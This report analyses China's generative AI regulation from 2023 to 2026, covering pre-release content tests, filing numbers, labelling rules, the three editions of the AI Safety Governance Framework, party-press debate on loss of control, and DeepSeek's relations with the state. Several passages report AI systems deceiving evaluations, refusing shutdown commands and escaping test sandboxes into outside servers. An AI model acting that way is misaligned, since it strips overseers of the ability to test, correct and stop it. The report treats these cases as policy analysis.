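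Ordinary consultation explains the direction of the changes less well. The most prominent revisions to the algorithm rules in 2021 added obligations, including protections for delivery workers after a magazine exposed how delivery apps drove them to break traffic laws. In 2023, most revisions removed obligations or promised help. The CAC also took just three months to turn the draft generative AI rules into a final text, compared with four for the algorithm rules and ten for the deepfake rules. Companies were waiting to launch their chatbots, which gave officials a reason to hurry.

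The changes probably came about through consultation, and many of them were probably shaped by the wish to catch up. The best evidence for the second point is the new articles on chips, computing and data, which address shortages that officials were worrying about in the same months. The change to the accuracy clause is poor evidence, because the clause needed fixing anyway.

The Carnegie Endowment suggests another possible reason for the easing. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan reaches far fewer people than a viral post on social media. Officials may have decided that chatbots threatened their control of information less than they had feared. That would have made concessions less risky, regardless of competition with the United States.

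### How Ernie Bot reached the public

Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect and five and a half months after the invitation-only launch. It first had to go through the CAC's approval process for generative AI.

The process grew out of the CAC's existing algorithm registry, which required companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion to file information within ten business days of starting operations. The Interim Measures refer to the same filing procedure and add a security assessment. A chatbot that millions of people use to discuss any subject falls under these requirements.

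The CAC's April draft required companies to complete both steps before offering a service. The corresponding article of the final text omits the word "before", but the practice stayed strict. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as registration plus an assessment that a model must pass before release. For a public chatbot, "filing" works more like a licence than a notification.

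Baidu went through this process before the CAC's standards committee, TC260, had published detailed tests. The committee issued a draft in October 2023 and a final version in February 2024, translated by CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Officials therefore can't have used the numbers below to approve the first version of Ernie Bot, although they may have used similar ones. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhang Linghan all helped draft the document, so some of the people and companies with an interest in looser rules helped decide how to measure compliance.

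A company such as Baidu first checks a new chatbot's training data. It may not use any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". Its staff then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be free of 31 listed risks. The company also uses automated tools to check at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must pass. The risks include subversion, damage to the country's image, several kinds of discrimination, copyright violations and, for sensitive uses such as medicine, serious factual errors.

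Next the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and tries at least 1,000 of them on the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable in each of three checks, one by human reviewers, one by a search for forbidden keywords and one by a separate model that classifies the answers.

The 90 per cent threshold is less strict than the political language of the Interim Measures. A model can pass with a listed risk in 100 of 1,000 answers. The committee requires at least 50 questions for each of the eight risks under socialist values, or 400 in a bank of 2,000. If a company wrote only the minimum, its model could fail half of those 400 questions, answer the rest of the bank acceptably and still score about 90 per cent.

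The company must also test which questions the model refuses. It prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and tries at least 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those. It also prepares 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these, so Baidu can't meet the standard by having Ernie Bot refuse every question about Chinese politics.

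The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. Its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for legal compliance sign the report, which the company submits to the regulator with its filing. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the CAC's specialist teams have also audited models themselves, focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions.

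The company's duties continue after approval. It must keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, update the list at least weekly, and refresh the test questions monthly. If a user enters illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row, or five times in a day, the company must take measures such as suspending service. The company must also repeat the assessment internally after an important update to the model.

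A national standard with largely the same tests took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), shows that the 90 per cent threshold and the size of the question banks did not change, and that DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, joined the list of drafters. The new version covers models that run on phones and requires regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the more demanding parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

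### From 64 approved services to 1,245

The CAC approved 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as an accelerating rate. The monthly rate rose less sharply than the annual totals, from about 14 approvals to about 20, because the Interim Measures were in force for only the last four and a half months of 2023.

Filings grew faster in 2025 and 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 new filings in 2025 and a total of 748. MLex counts the total from April 2024, but 748 is the sum of the yearly figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025, so it must include 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026, an increase of 497 in ten months, or about 50 a month.

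The CAC separately counts applications that use an already approved model, such as a shopping app that sends customers' questions to Ernie Bot. These applications go through a simpler registration with a local cyberspace office, and 955 had completed it by the end of October. The developer must show users the name of the underlying model and its filing or registration number.

ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) points out that neither figure measures how many models China has developed or how many companies work in the field. A company can file several services, and a model that no one offers to the public needs no filing. The numbers also don't reliably show how strict the CAC is, because its announcement lists approvals but not applications or refusals. A growing total could mean that approval has become easier or that more companies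 have applied.

The process has not stopped companies from releasing products on a large scale. ABC Color cites an official estimate of more than 700 million users of generative AI in China by the end of June 2026, over half the population.

### Labels on AI-generated content

On labelling, by contrast, the CAC has added requirements in stages. It first required conspicuous labels on fabricated video and audio in November 2019, about three months after the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store and set off a public argument about deepfakes. The 2022 deepfake rules extended the labelling requirements, and the Interim Measures required generative AI companies to follow those rules.

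In March 2025 regulators adopted separate rules for labelling AI-generated content, which took effect that September. Companies must attach visible notices and put hidden labels in the file's metadata, which software can read after the file has moved to another platform. A technical standard in force since 1 September 2025 sets the format of both. A guide for companies by Tech Jack Solutions lists it as the only mandatory standard of the four for generative AI that took effect that year. The other three, including the one with the test questions, are formally recommendations, though a company seeking approval has good reason to follow them.

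The 2025 labelling rules seem to be more the next step in a long project than a reaction to DeepSeek's R1. They came two months after R1's success, and the Carnegie Endowment counts them among the signs that China tightened control again once its companies had caught up. But regulators had required some form of labelling since 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Regulators have also begun to act against violations. In February 2026 they were cracking down on false information posted without AI labels, according to a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

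### The postponed AI law

Chinese scholars and officials had been discussing a general AI law since before ChatGPT. Such a law would have come from the legislature and outranked the CAC's rules. It could also have covered uses of AI that the Interim Measures leave out, such as companies' internal systems. In June 2023, between the draft and final versions of the Interim Measures, the State Council included an AI law in its legislative plan for the year.

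China did not go on to pass a general AI law. As late as January 2025, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a draft had been circulating since 2023 and that China might pass a law that year. Instead, in October 2025, the legislature amended the existing Cybersecurity Law to add language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. Zhang and colleagues' survey of China's AI regulations in 2026 includes this amendment but no general AI law.

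The Carnegie Endowment attributes the delay to a wish to help companies, which had also led to the softening of the Interim Measures. This is plausible because a broad law would have bound developers for years while the technology was changing quickly. But the State Council put the law on its agenda in the middle of the supposed loosening, so leaders cannot have thought from the start that it would hinder catching up. The CAC's habit of issuing narrow rules and revising them also made a general law less urgent.

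In November 2026, more than three years after the Interim Measures took effect, the CAC was still citing them as the basis for approving new services.

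## Loss of human control in official safety documents, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 rules make a company responsible for what its chatbot writes, but a more capable model could also do harm by acting, for instance by breaking into computers, copying itself to other machines or resisting attempts to switch it off. The worst outcome of this kind is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The standards committee TC260 touched on this risk in October 2023, when it asked companies, in draft requirements for generative AI, to be wary of models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. But the 31 risks in its tests included no such behaviour.

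In July 2024 the party's Central Committee gave AI safety a place in national policy. The decision of its Third Plenum, a full meeting devoted mostly to economic reform, refers to governing AI twice. The Central Committee called for a system of AI safety supervision (人工智能安全监管制度) in a passage on public safety that also covers food, medicines, biosecurity and workplace accidents. It called for better mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI in a passage on culture and online opinion.

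The second passage suggests that the drafters saw AI as a possible cause of accidents as well as of forbidden speech. But the same sentence deals with cybersecurity, and *anquan* can mean "security", so they may have been thinking mainly of hacking. The Central Committee did not specify a particular danger, a supervising agency or any duties for companies.

### Three editions of the Framework

TC260 went into more detail two months later, on 9 September 2024, when it published the first edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks and countermeasures. According to the committee's English text, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the framework is meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese proposal for international cooperation. The committee revised the framework on 15 September 2025 and 14 September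 2026.

All three editions came out during the annual national cybersecurity week, so their dates are weak evidence of which events prompted them. The yearly update also helps the CAC keep its influence over AI policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

The table compares what each edition added about loss of control. The first two rows are based on Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*, a Swedish summary of reporting by Reuters. The third is based on a South Korean analysis, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026).

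| Edition | Danger | How certain | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself and seeks power | Cannot be ruled out in future | First official catalogue of risks and countermeasures |
| September 2025 | AI makes a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then starts gathering resources | Possible in future | A principle of trustworthy use and preventing loss of control |
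| September 2026 | Models deceive evaluations and refuse commands to shut down | Analysed as actual cases | Controls on AI agents from launch to retirement, and five levels of risk |

The possibility of a sudden leap in AI abilities, added in 2025, matters for regulation. If abilities grow slowly, regulators can detect a danger early by testing each new model, but after a sudden leap they would learn little from their last test.

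The committee kept the overall structure of the first edition and mainly refined how it classifies and grades risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Companies and regulators are to grade a system by where and on what scale people use it, and by how intelligent it is. The last criterion means that a more capable model could need stricter treatment than a weaker one doing the same job. Zhang and colleagues also point to passages on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and to a call for more agreement on tackling loss of control together.

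*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The paper presents the edition as the view of technical experts and policy advisers, so it is good evidence of what people around the regulators believed, but not of what the Politburo believed.

The third edition is more clearly linked to the top leadership. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee prepared it under the CAC's guidance and adopted "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability" as a guiding principle. Xi had used these words two months earlier in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he also called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The committee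 had probably started its revision before the speech, but his words made it easier for officials to write about loss of control without seeming alarmist.

According to Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing cited by OhmyNews, the first edition covered risks inside AI systems and in their use. The second added wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics, and the third concentrated on agents and robots because an agent's computations can now have physical consequences.

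The committee advises operators to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, and to have a person approve high-risk operations. When operators retire an agent, they should withdraw its credentials and remove any processes still running. Most of this is ordinary computer security and would help against a hacked or badly built agent. It would also limit the damage from an agent that pursued a goal nobody gave it, unless the agent found a way around the controls.

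Loss of control is still one item in a long list. The third edition also covers information that threatens the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity and the limits that climate targets place on computing. It treats supply cuts caused by foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. The Chinese committee listed both the risk of technology escaping human beings and the risk of it escaping the order of state and society, so OhmyNews oversimplifies when it concludes that Americans fear the first and China fears the second. But the list is too broad to show which of these risks Chinese officials would spend money on first.

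A CAC-linked report on frontier risks, also from September 2026, is narrower. Samm Sacks (2026) writes in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* that a reader could mistake it for an American or European safety memo. The report covers attacks on power, transport and health systems as well as a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and it recommends assessing systems before deployment and monitoring them afterwards.

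### What the documents require of developers

Companies can ignore most of these texts without breaking the law. The compulsory test before release is still the one under the 2023 Interim Measures, which is mostly about content. The other measures ask for the following:

| Measure | Status | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Party instruction to the state | Nothing directly |
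| The Framework, 2024–2026 | Non-binding guidance | Tests and safeguards, as recommendations |
| National emergency plan, February 2025 | Government plan | No test of models |
| Emergency guide for generative AI, September 2025 | Non-binding guidance | Monitoring, preparation and a response to incidents |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment, October 2025 | Binding law | No specific test |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Official guidelines | The ability to detect, block and reverse faulty behaviour |
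| Industry commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Voluntary | Tests before and after release |

The national emergency plan lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents among the areas for mass monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, meaning events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The list is weak evidence for this because it also includes data security, and data breaches rarely kill anyone. The plan does show that AI was part of the state's emergency planning two months before Xi asked the Politburo for early warning and emergency response systems.

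TC260's emergency guide is more practical. The committee sorted incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and backdoors, into ten types and four levels of severity. It advised companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically in real time, respond quickly to incidents and review their response afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the guide lacks a way to find dangerous abilities before an incident. They propose that companies test models for such abilities at set intervals and decide in advance which results would require more safeguards. In June 2026 they were still recommending that regulators make tests for catastrophic risks compulsory, which suggests that no such requirement existed.

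The Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of the measures in the table. But its new article on AI assigns tasks to the state, which is to support research, build computing infrastructure and monitor risks, so a developer can't violate it by failing to test a model. Regulators can cite the article when they write stricter rules.

State-linked bodies test models for dangerous abilities themselves. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could use a model to produce complete attack code, which is a question about what the model can do rather than whether its answers are politically acceptable.

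The May 2026 guidelines on agents contain the most concrete requirement about control. According to Realtid, developers must be able to notice when an agent behaves wrongly, intervene, block the action and restore the earlier state, and the user must be able to make the final decision. An inspector could check this by asking for a demonstration, but a developer could pass without finding out whether its model would try to evade the block.

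Regulators have made binding rules where AI harms users directly. Sacks describes a new regulation on companion chatbots that responds to the risk that users may harm themselves. Many companies told her in the summer of 2026 that they worried about complying, and some had removed their agents from app stores. In September, China's highest court held that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but it applies only after someone has been harmed and can trace the harm to a particular system.

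### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. Zhang and colleagues report that the companies promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by attacking their own models to find weaknesses and by checking alignment. A July 2025 revision added a commitment to assess misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. The companies promised more tests than regulators required, but they can decide for themselves which dangers "frontier fields" covers.

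The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit institute, and Concordia AI offered a more exact risk management framework that month. It sets thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight. If it crosses a "red line", its developer may have to restrict further work or keep it from the public. A model crosses one red line, for example, if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain. The laboratory and Concordia AI meant the framework as an example for other developers and could not impose it.

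DeepSeek adopted a similar approach in December 2026. It named four systemic risks: cybercrime, chemical or biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), DeepSeek may withhold a model's weights if the model reaches the limit for one of these risks, unless the company's analysis documents a margin of safety.

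Keeping this promise would be a significant sacrifice for DeepSeek, which built its reputation on open-weight models that anyone can download, run and modify. Once the weights are public, the company can't recall them, and users can remove safeguards. But DeepSeek sets the limits and does the analysis itself, and it keeps the documentation internal. Its earlier record gives outsiders little evidence to judge it by, because it reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but did not publish the results.

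Actualno calls the new policy a direct result of more capable models and the third edition of the Framework, but DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. The Framework may have encouraged the company, but public evidence doesn't show that it caused the change.

Chinese companies still rarely publish the results of safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno, counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released in recent years and found published safety results for 3.6 per cent, or about 31. Companies may have tested many of the others privately, as DeepSeek did, but outsiders can't tell which.

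### The *Qiushi* article on human survival

On 16 November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article that went further than any edition of the Framework. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

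An intelligence explosion usually means that an AI system improves itself, becomes better at improving itself and quickly becomes far more capable than people. This meaning fits the *Qiushi* article better than a looser one, because Qing Yuan wrote earlier in the article that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution and that older methods of assessment can't predict the limits of their abilities. Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). That reading is possible because Chinese also has a more literal word for "explosion" (爆炸).

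The warning is one sentence in a paragraph about dangers that cross borders. The sentences before it cover faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could make conflicts escalate. Qing Yuan uses all these dangers to argue that no country can manage AI alone, but doesn't propose slowing development. Elsewhere in the article, Qing Yuan complains that a few rich countries hold 87 per cent of large models while most developing countries are left out.

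*Qiushi* is among the most authoritative publications in China, so its editors probably considered the sentence about human survival carefully before printing it. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet of that rank. The byline, Qing Yuan, lists no office and may be a pen name, so the article isn't a commitment by the leadership. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, but did not mention human survival, in the passages on risk that the party press quoted from his July speech.

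Later publications also suggest that the article was one view the party allowed into print, not a change of policy. Two weeks later the *People's Daily* carried an essay, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, by Zhang Hongshi (2026), the head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang listed systems getting out of control among the risks and called for closer monitoring, audit records and a human fallback for high-risk systems, but did not mention an intelligence explosion or human survival. In the meantime, *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, in the *Global Times*, had mocked an American newspaper column that predicted an AI panic in China. It claimed that public discussion in China was more "clear-eyed" than in the United States.

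Party publications had disagreed about the danger for months. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview about superintelligence, conducted by a *People's Daily* commentator and headlined "Better slow than sorry". In June, a sister magazine of *Qiushi* published the opposite view in Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026). Yang argued that AI is a tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own, and that panic about machines replacing people comes from not understanding the technology and could lead to strategic mistakes.

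Six weeks later, Zhong Yan (2026) argued in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？*, an article on *Qiushi*'s website, that a capable AI system pursuing one goal with enough tools may remove whatever stands in its way, even if it is neither conscious nor malicious. Zhong's example was an incident that month in which two OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

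### Borrowed language and weak enforcement

Zhong's article supports the objection that Chinese writers borrowed these fears from abroad. The incident it discussed was American, and Zhong cited Elon Musk's warnings, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of escaping control completely. Zhong also used the incident to criticize American policy for leaving safety to the market. Officials can also use borrowed fears to look responsible abroad. A day after the third edition came out, a foreign ministry spokesman responded to a question about warnings from American AI researchers by calling for stronger safeguards against AI "getting out of control" and pointing to the new edition, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders'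 Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

However, the wording became more specific with each edition, which simple copying would not explain well. In two years the committee went from describing a remote possibility to citing actual cases, and it added controls designed for agents. Calling the debate "foreign" is also misleading, because Chinese scientists took part in it. The computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan signed a September 2024 international statement that asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies. By August 2026 the worrying cases included a Chinese model as well as American ones. Realtid reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the sandbox, an isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute that month.

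Loss of control may not be a high priority for Beijing, despite the more specific wording. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. The security minister's list of six AI risks, as reported in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, fits this view. It includes political rumours, cyberattacks and leaks of secrets, but not loss of human control.

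The complaint about weak enforcement is harder to answer, because officials make it themselves. Wang Zhiwei works at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped draft the third edition. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), he said regular professional testing was urgently needed for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Without such tests, regulators depend largely on what companies tell them about their own models.

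The police reached a similar conclusion after inspecting registered models and services nationwide in 2026. Most operators still focused their safeguards on reducing wrong outputs and had no verifiable control over how people used the output and data, according to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). More than 60 per cent of companies had problems with their training data, and more than 200 services had not met basic cybersecurity requirements. The police reminded companies that filing a model with the CAC does not prove it is safe.

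The inspectors looked for false rumours, fraud, security holes and mishandled data. They also wrote that a model cannot directly commit a crime. They wrote this less than three months after TC260 published its advice on controlling agents that act on their own.

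## DeepSeek and the Politburo session of April 2025

Chinese officials spent 2023 and 2024 helping the country's companies catch up with ChatGPT. The company that came closest, DeepSeek in Hangzhou, had no state investors. It belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it with the fund's money.

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, on 26 December 2024, and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek released it as an open-weight model and announced that it matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning (DeepSeek, 2025). Over the next hundred days, Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping both met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018.

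| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 |
| Early January 2025 | The State Council issues guidance on government investment funds |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 around noon, and Liang meets Li Qiang that afternoon |
| January | The Bank of China announces 1 trillion yuan of finance for AI |
| 17 February | Xi meets private entrepreneurs, including Liang |
| 5 March | Li Qiang presents the government work report |
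| 25 April | The Politburo holds a study session on AI |
| 29 April | Xi visits an incubator for AI companies in Shanghai |

### The premier's invitation

On the day of R1's release, Liang went straight to Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, according to Geopolitechs. Premier Li Qiang was holding a symposium there on the draft of his annual work report to the legislature. His staff couldn't have assembled the nine speakers in an afternoon, so they must have invited Liang before R1 came out, although no public account gives the date of the invitation. The meeting can't have been a response to R1's success, and investors abroad reacted to the model only about a week later.

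The invitation may have been a response to V3, which had come out 25 days earlier. Two days after the release, the state broadcaster's English service published *DeepSeek-V3 model* (Gong, 2024), which presented V3 as a cheap and open challenge to OpenAI. DeepSeek was already known in the Chinese industry for low prices, and people called it "the Pinduoduo of AI" after a discount shopping app.

The invitation may also have been fairly routine. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* reports that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, attended a similar symposium in January 2024. The founder of MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, spoke at the January 2026 symposium. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier* counts him as the second head of a model developer to take part, after Liang, but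 that count omits Robin Li, whose company makes Ernie Bot. The premier's staff seem to invite one AI executive most years. In 2025 they chose the head of a small laboratory over the heads of much larger companies, which shows that they knew of DeepSeek and thought well of it.

The other speakers included an economist, a banker, two robotics experts, a librarian and an Olympic gymnast. The official account of Li Qiang's remarks covers fiscal policy, reform and innovation in general, but not AI.

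Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) noted that Zhejiang province had listed High-Flyer as a "National High-tech Enterprise" in 2023, and suggested that DeepSeek had support at the highest level of government. The listing brings tax breaks and access to subsidies, but it is common among Chinese technology companies, so it is weak evidence of interest from national leaders.

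Dawn's *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025), a Reuters report, describes a more distant relationship between DeepSeek and the state. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, spent 1.2 billion yuan on two computing clusters in 2020 and 2021, the second with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Securities regulators wanted to know why a hedge fund needed so many, but decided not to intervene. That decision is the best-documented help that DeepSeek got from the state before 2025. The cluster was already running when the United States banned exports of the A100 to China in 2022.

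The *People's Daily* reported the premier's meeting on its front page the next day. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025), published a day later, called the company a rising star. On 27 January, when R1 was already famous abroad, the state broadcaster's English service published a profile, *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025), with a picture of Liang speaking at the meeting. A reader could easily have taken the meeting as the government's response to R1.

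### Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs and the work report

Liang attended a second high-level meeting on 17 February, when Xi met with a group of private entrepreneurs. By then R1 had become a worldwide success, so this invitation could well have been a response to it. But the meeting was about the private sector as a whole. In Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), Xi promises private companies equal access to markets, easier financing and legal protection, and does not mention AI.

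Xinhua named six entrepreneurs who spoke, from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the farming company New Hope, the chip designer Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the electronics company Xiaomi. Liang was not among them. The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi* relied on a social media account of the state broadcaster to confirm that he attended. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* later described the event as a meeting with "top AI leaders", which is misleading because the group included entrepreneurs from other industries, such as farming.

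The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate on AGI reads the meeting as a sign that the crackdown on technology companies was over, and argues that DeepSeek was useful to Xi because its success had restored some confidence in the economy. The sceptic also notes that hardware makers got the most prestigious seats. The believer replies that Huawei, which had one of those seats, designs China's AI chips.

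In his work report on 5 March, Li Qiang promised to continue AI Plus, which had first appeared in the previous year's report, and to support the "extensive application of large-scale AI models". The Chinese government's *Chinese robots show skills* (2025) lists the products he wanted developed, among them AI-enabled phones and computers, connected cars and intelligent robots. In China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*, a deputy head of the drafting group explains the passage as a renewed commitment to the initiative. The government didn't publish the January draft, so outsiders can't tell whether the drafters added the words on large models after they met Liang. Liang may have asked for a national effort to build AGI, his company's stated aim, but the report didn't announce one.

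### City governments and state companies adopt DeepSeek

The response outside Beijing was much faster. By 26 February, at least 13 city governments and 10 state-owned energy companies said they had installed DeepSeek's models, and Dawn reports that no other company's models had spread through the state as quickly. The Carnegie Endowment describes doctors using DeepSeek to help plan treatment and officials using it in searches for missing people.

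The way DeepSeek released R1 probably helped city governments adopt it. They could download the model for free and run it on their own servers, without sending documents to DeepSeek. The company also published six smaller models for weaker machines. Installing one of these costs an office little, so a public announcement of "deployment" is poor evidence of how much its staff used the model.

Officials also had political reasons to hurry. Alfred Wu, a Singapore-based scholar of Chinese policymaking, told Reuters that Xi and Li had signalled their approval and that "now everyone just endorses it". Carnegie compares the rush to the one after the 2017 AI plan, but this time many local governments joined in despite heavy debts. Private investors were more cautious, and venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter from a year earlier.

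*开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个"首次"* (2025), a policy brief dated 1 April and carried on a commerce ministry website, gives one rationale for the enthusiasm. It argues that DeepSeek had opened a second path for developing large models and that cheaper deployment would bring related software and hardware into wide use. It recommends that China use the momentum of open source to spread AI more widely. The brief is non-binding advice, but it treats R1 mainly as a means of getting AI into use, as the city governments did.

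### New state funds

Several large state funding measures came out in the same weeks as R1 but were not a reaction to it. The State Council's guidance on government investment funds, for example, appeared in early January after discussions in December, before R1 was public. In it, the council told central and local funds to stop duplicating each other, invest earlier and for longer, and accept more risk. ChinaTalk estimates that local governments account for about 80 per cent of investment of this kind, so the guidance mattered to start-ups.

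Later in January, the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years, in the form of equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. The NDRC, other ministries and most of the large technology companies attended the launch. It took place at most 11 days after R1's release, which is too soon for the bank to have prepared a programme of this size in response.

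The headline figure also overstates the effort on frontier models. ChinaTalk puts it at about $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year that the backers of Stargate, an American data centre project, intended to spend. The Chinese money was also meant for robots, drones and other low-altitude aircraft, biomanufacturing and new materials. Loans must be repaid, and state banks tend to avoid risky research. But the bank's chairman named computing centres in China's eight designated hubs as a priority, and developers of large models need such centres.

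The government also created a 60 billion yuan fund for the whole AI industry, from chips to applications. ECNS, a state news service, mentions it among the measures that encourage companies to experiment. This is apparently the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. According to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, that fund later took part in DeepSeek's first outside financing round, which raised $7 billion and closed in June 2026.

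A national fund acquired part of DeepSeek 17 months after R1's release. By then, officials had praised and used the company's models for more than a year. They had also been willing to finance it early on, since the Bank of China offered it a low-interest loan in early 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that The Standard's *DeepSeek founder in no rush to make money* summarizes.

### Controls on staff and investors

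Officials began to guard DeepSeek as well as promote it. Zhejiang's provincial government screened potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person, and DeepSeek's executives restricted foreign travel for some of the staff who develop its models. The Information first reported both measures, citing people familiar with the company or the situation. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that staff had to hand in their passports and that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered this. Carnegie reports that the province also told headhunters to stop recruiting DeepSeek's employees.

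Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang also advised other AI executives against visiting the United States, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, though there was no formal ban. Officials reportedly feared that the executives might reveal technical information, or that the Americans might detain one of them to gain leverage in negotiations. Executives who still chose to travel had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards, according to The Korea Times (2025).

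Liang declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris that February, but this is weak evidence of a ban because he already avoided publicity and hadn't spoken to the media since July 2024. One person familiar with official thinking told Reuters that Beijing had instructed DeepSeek not to talk to journalists without approval, for fear that too much hype would attract unwanted attention.

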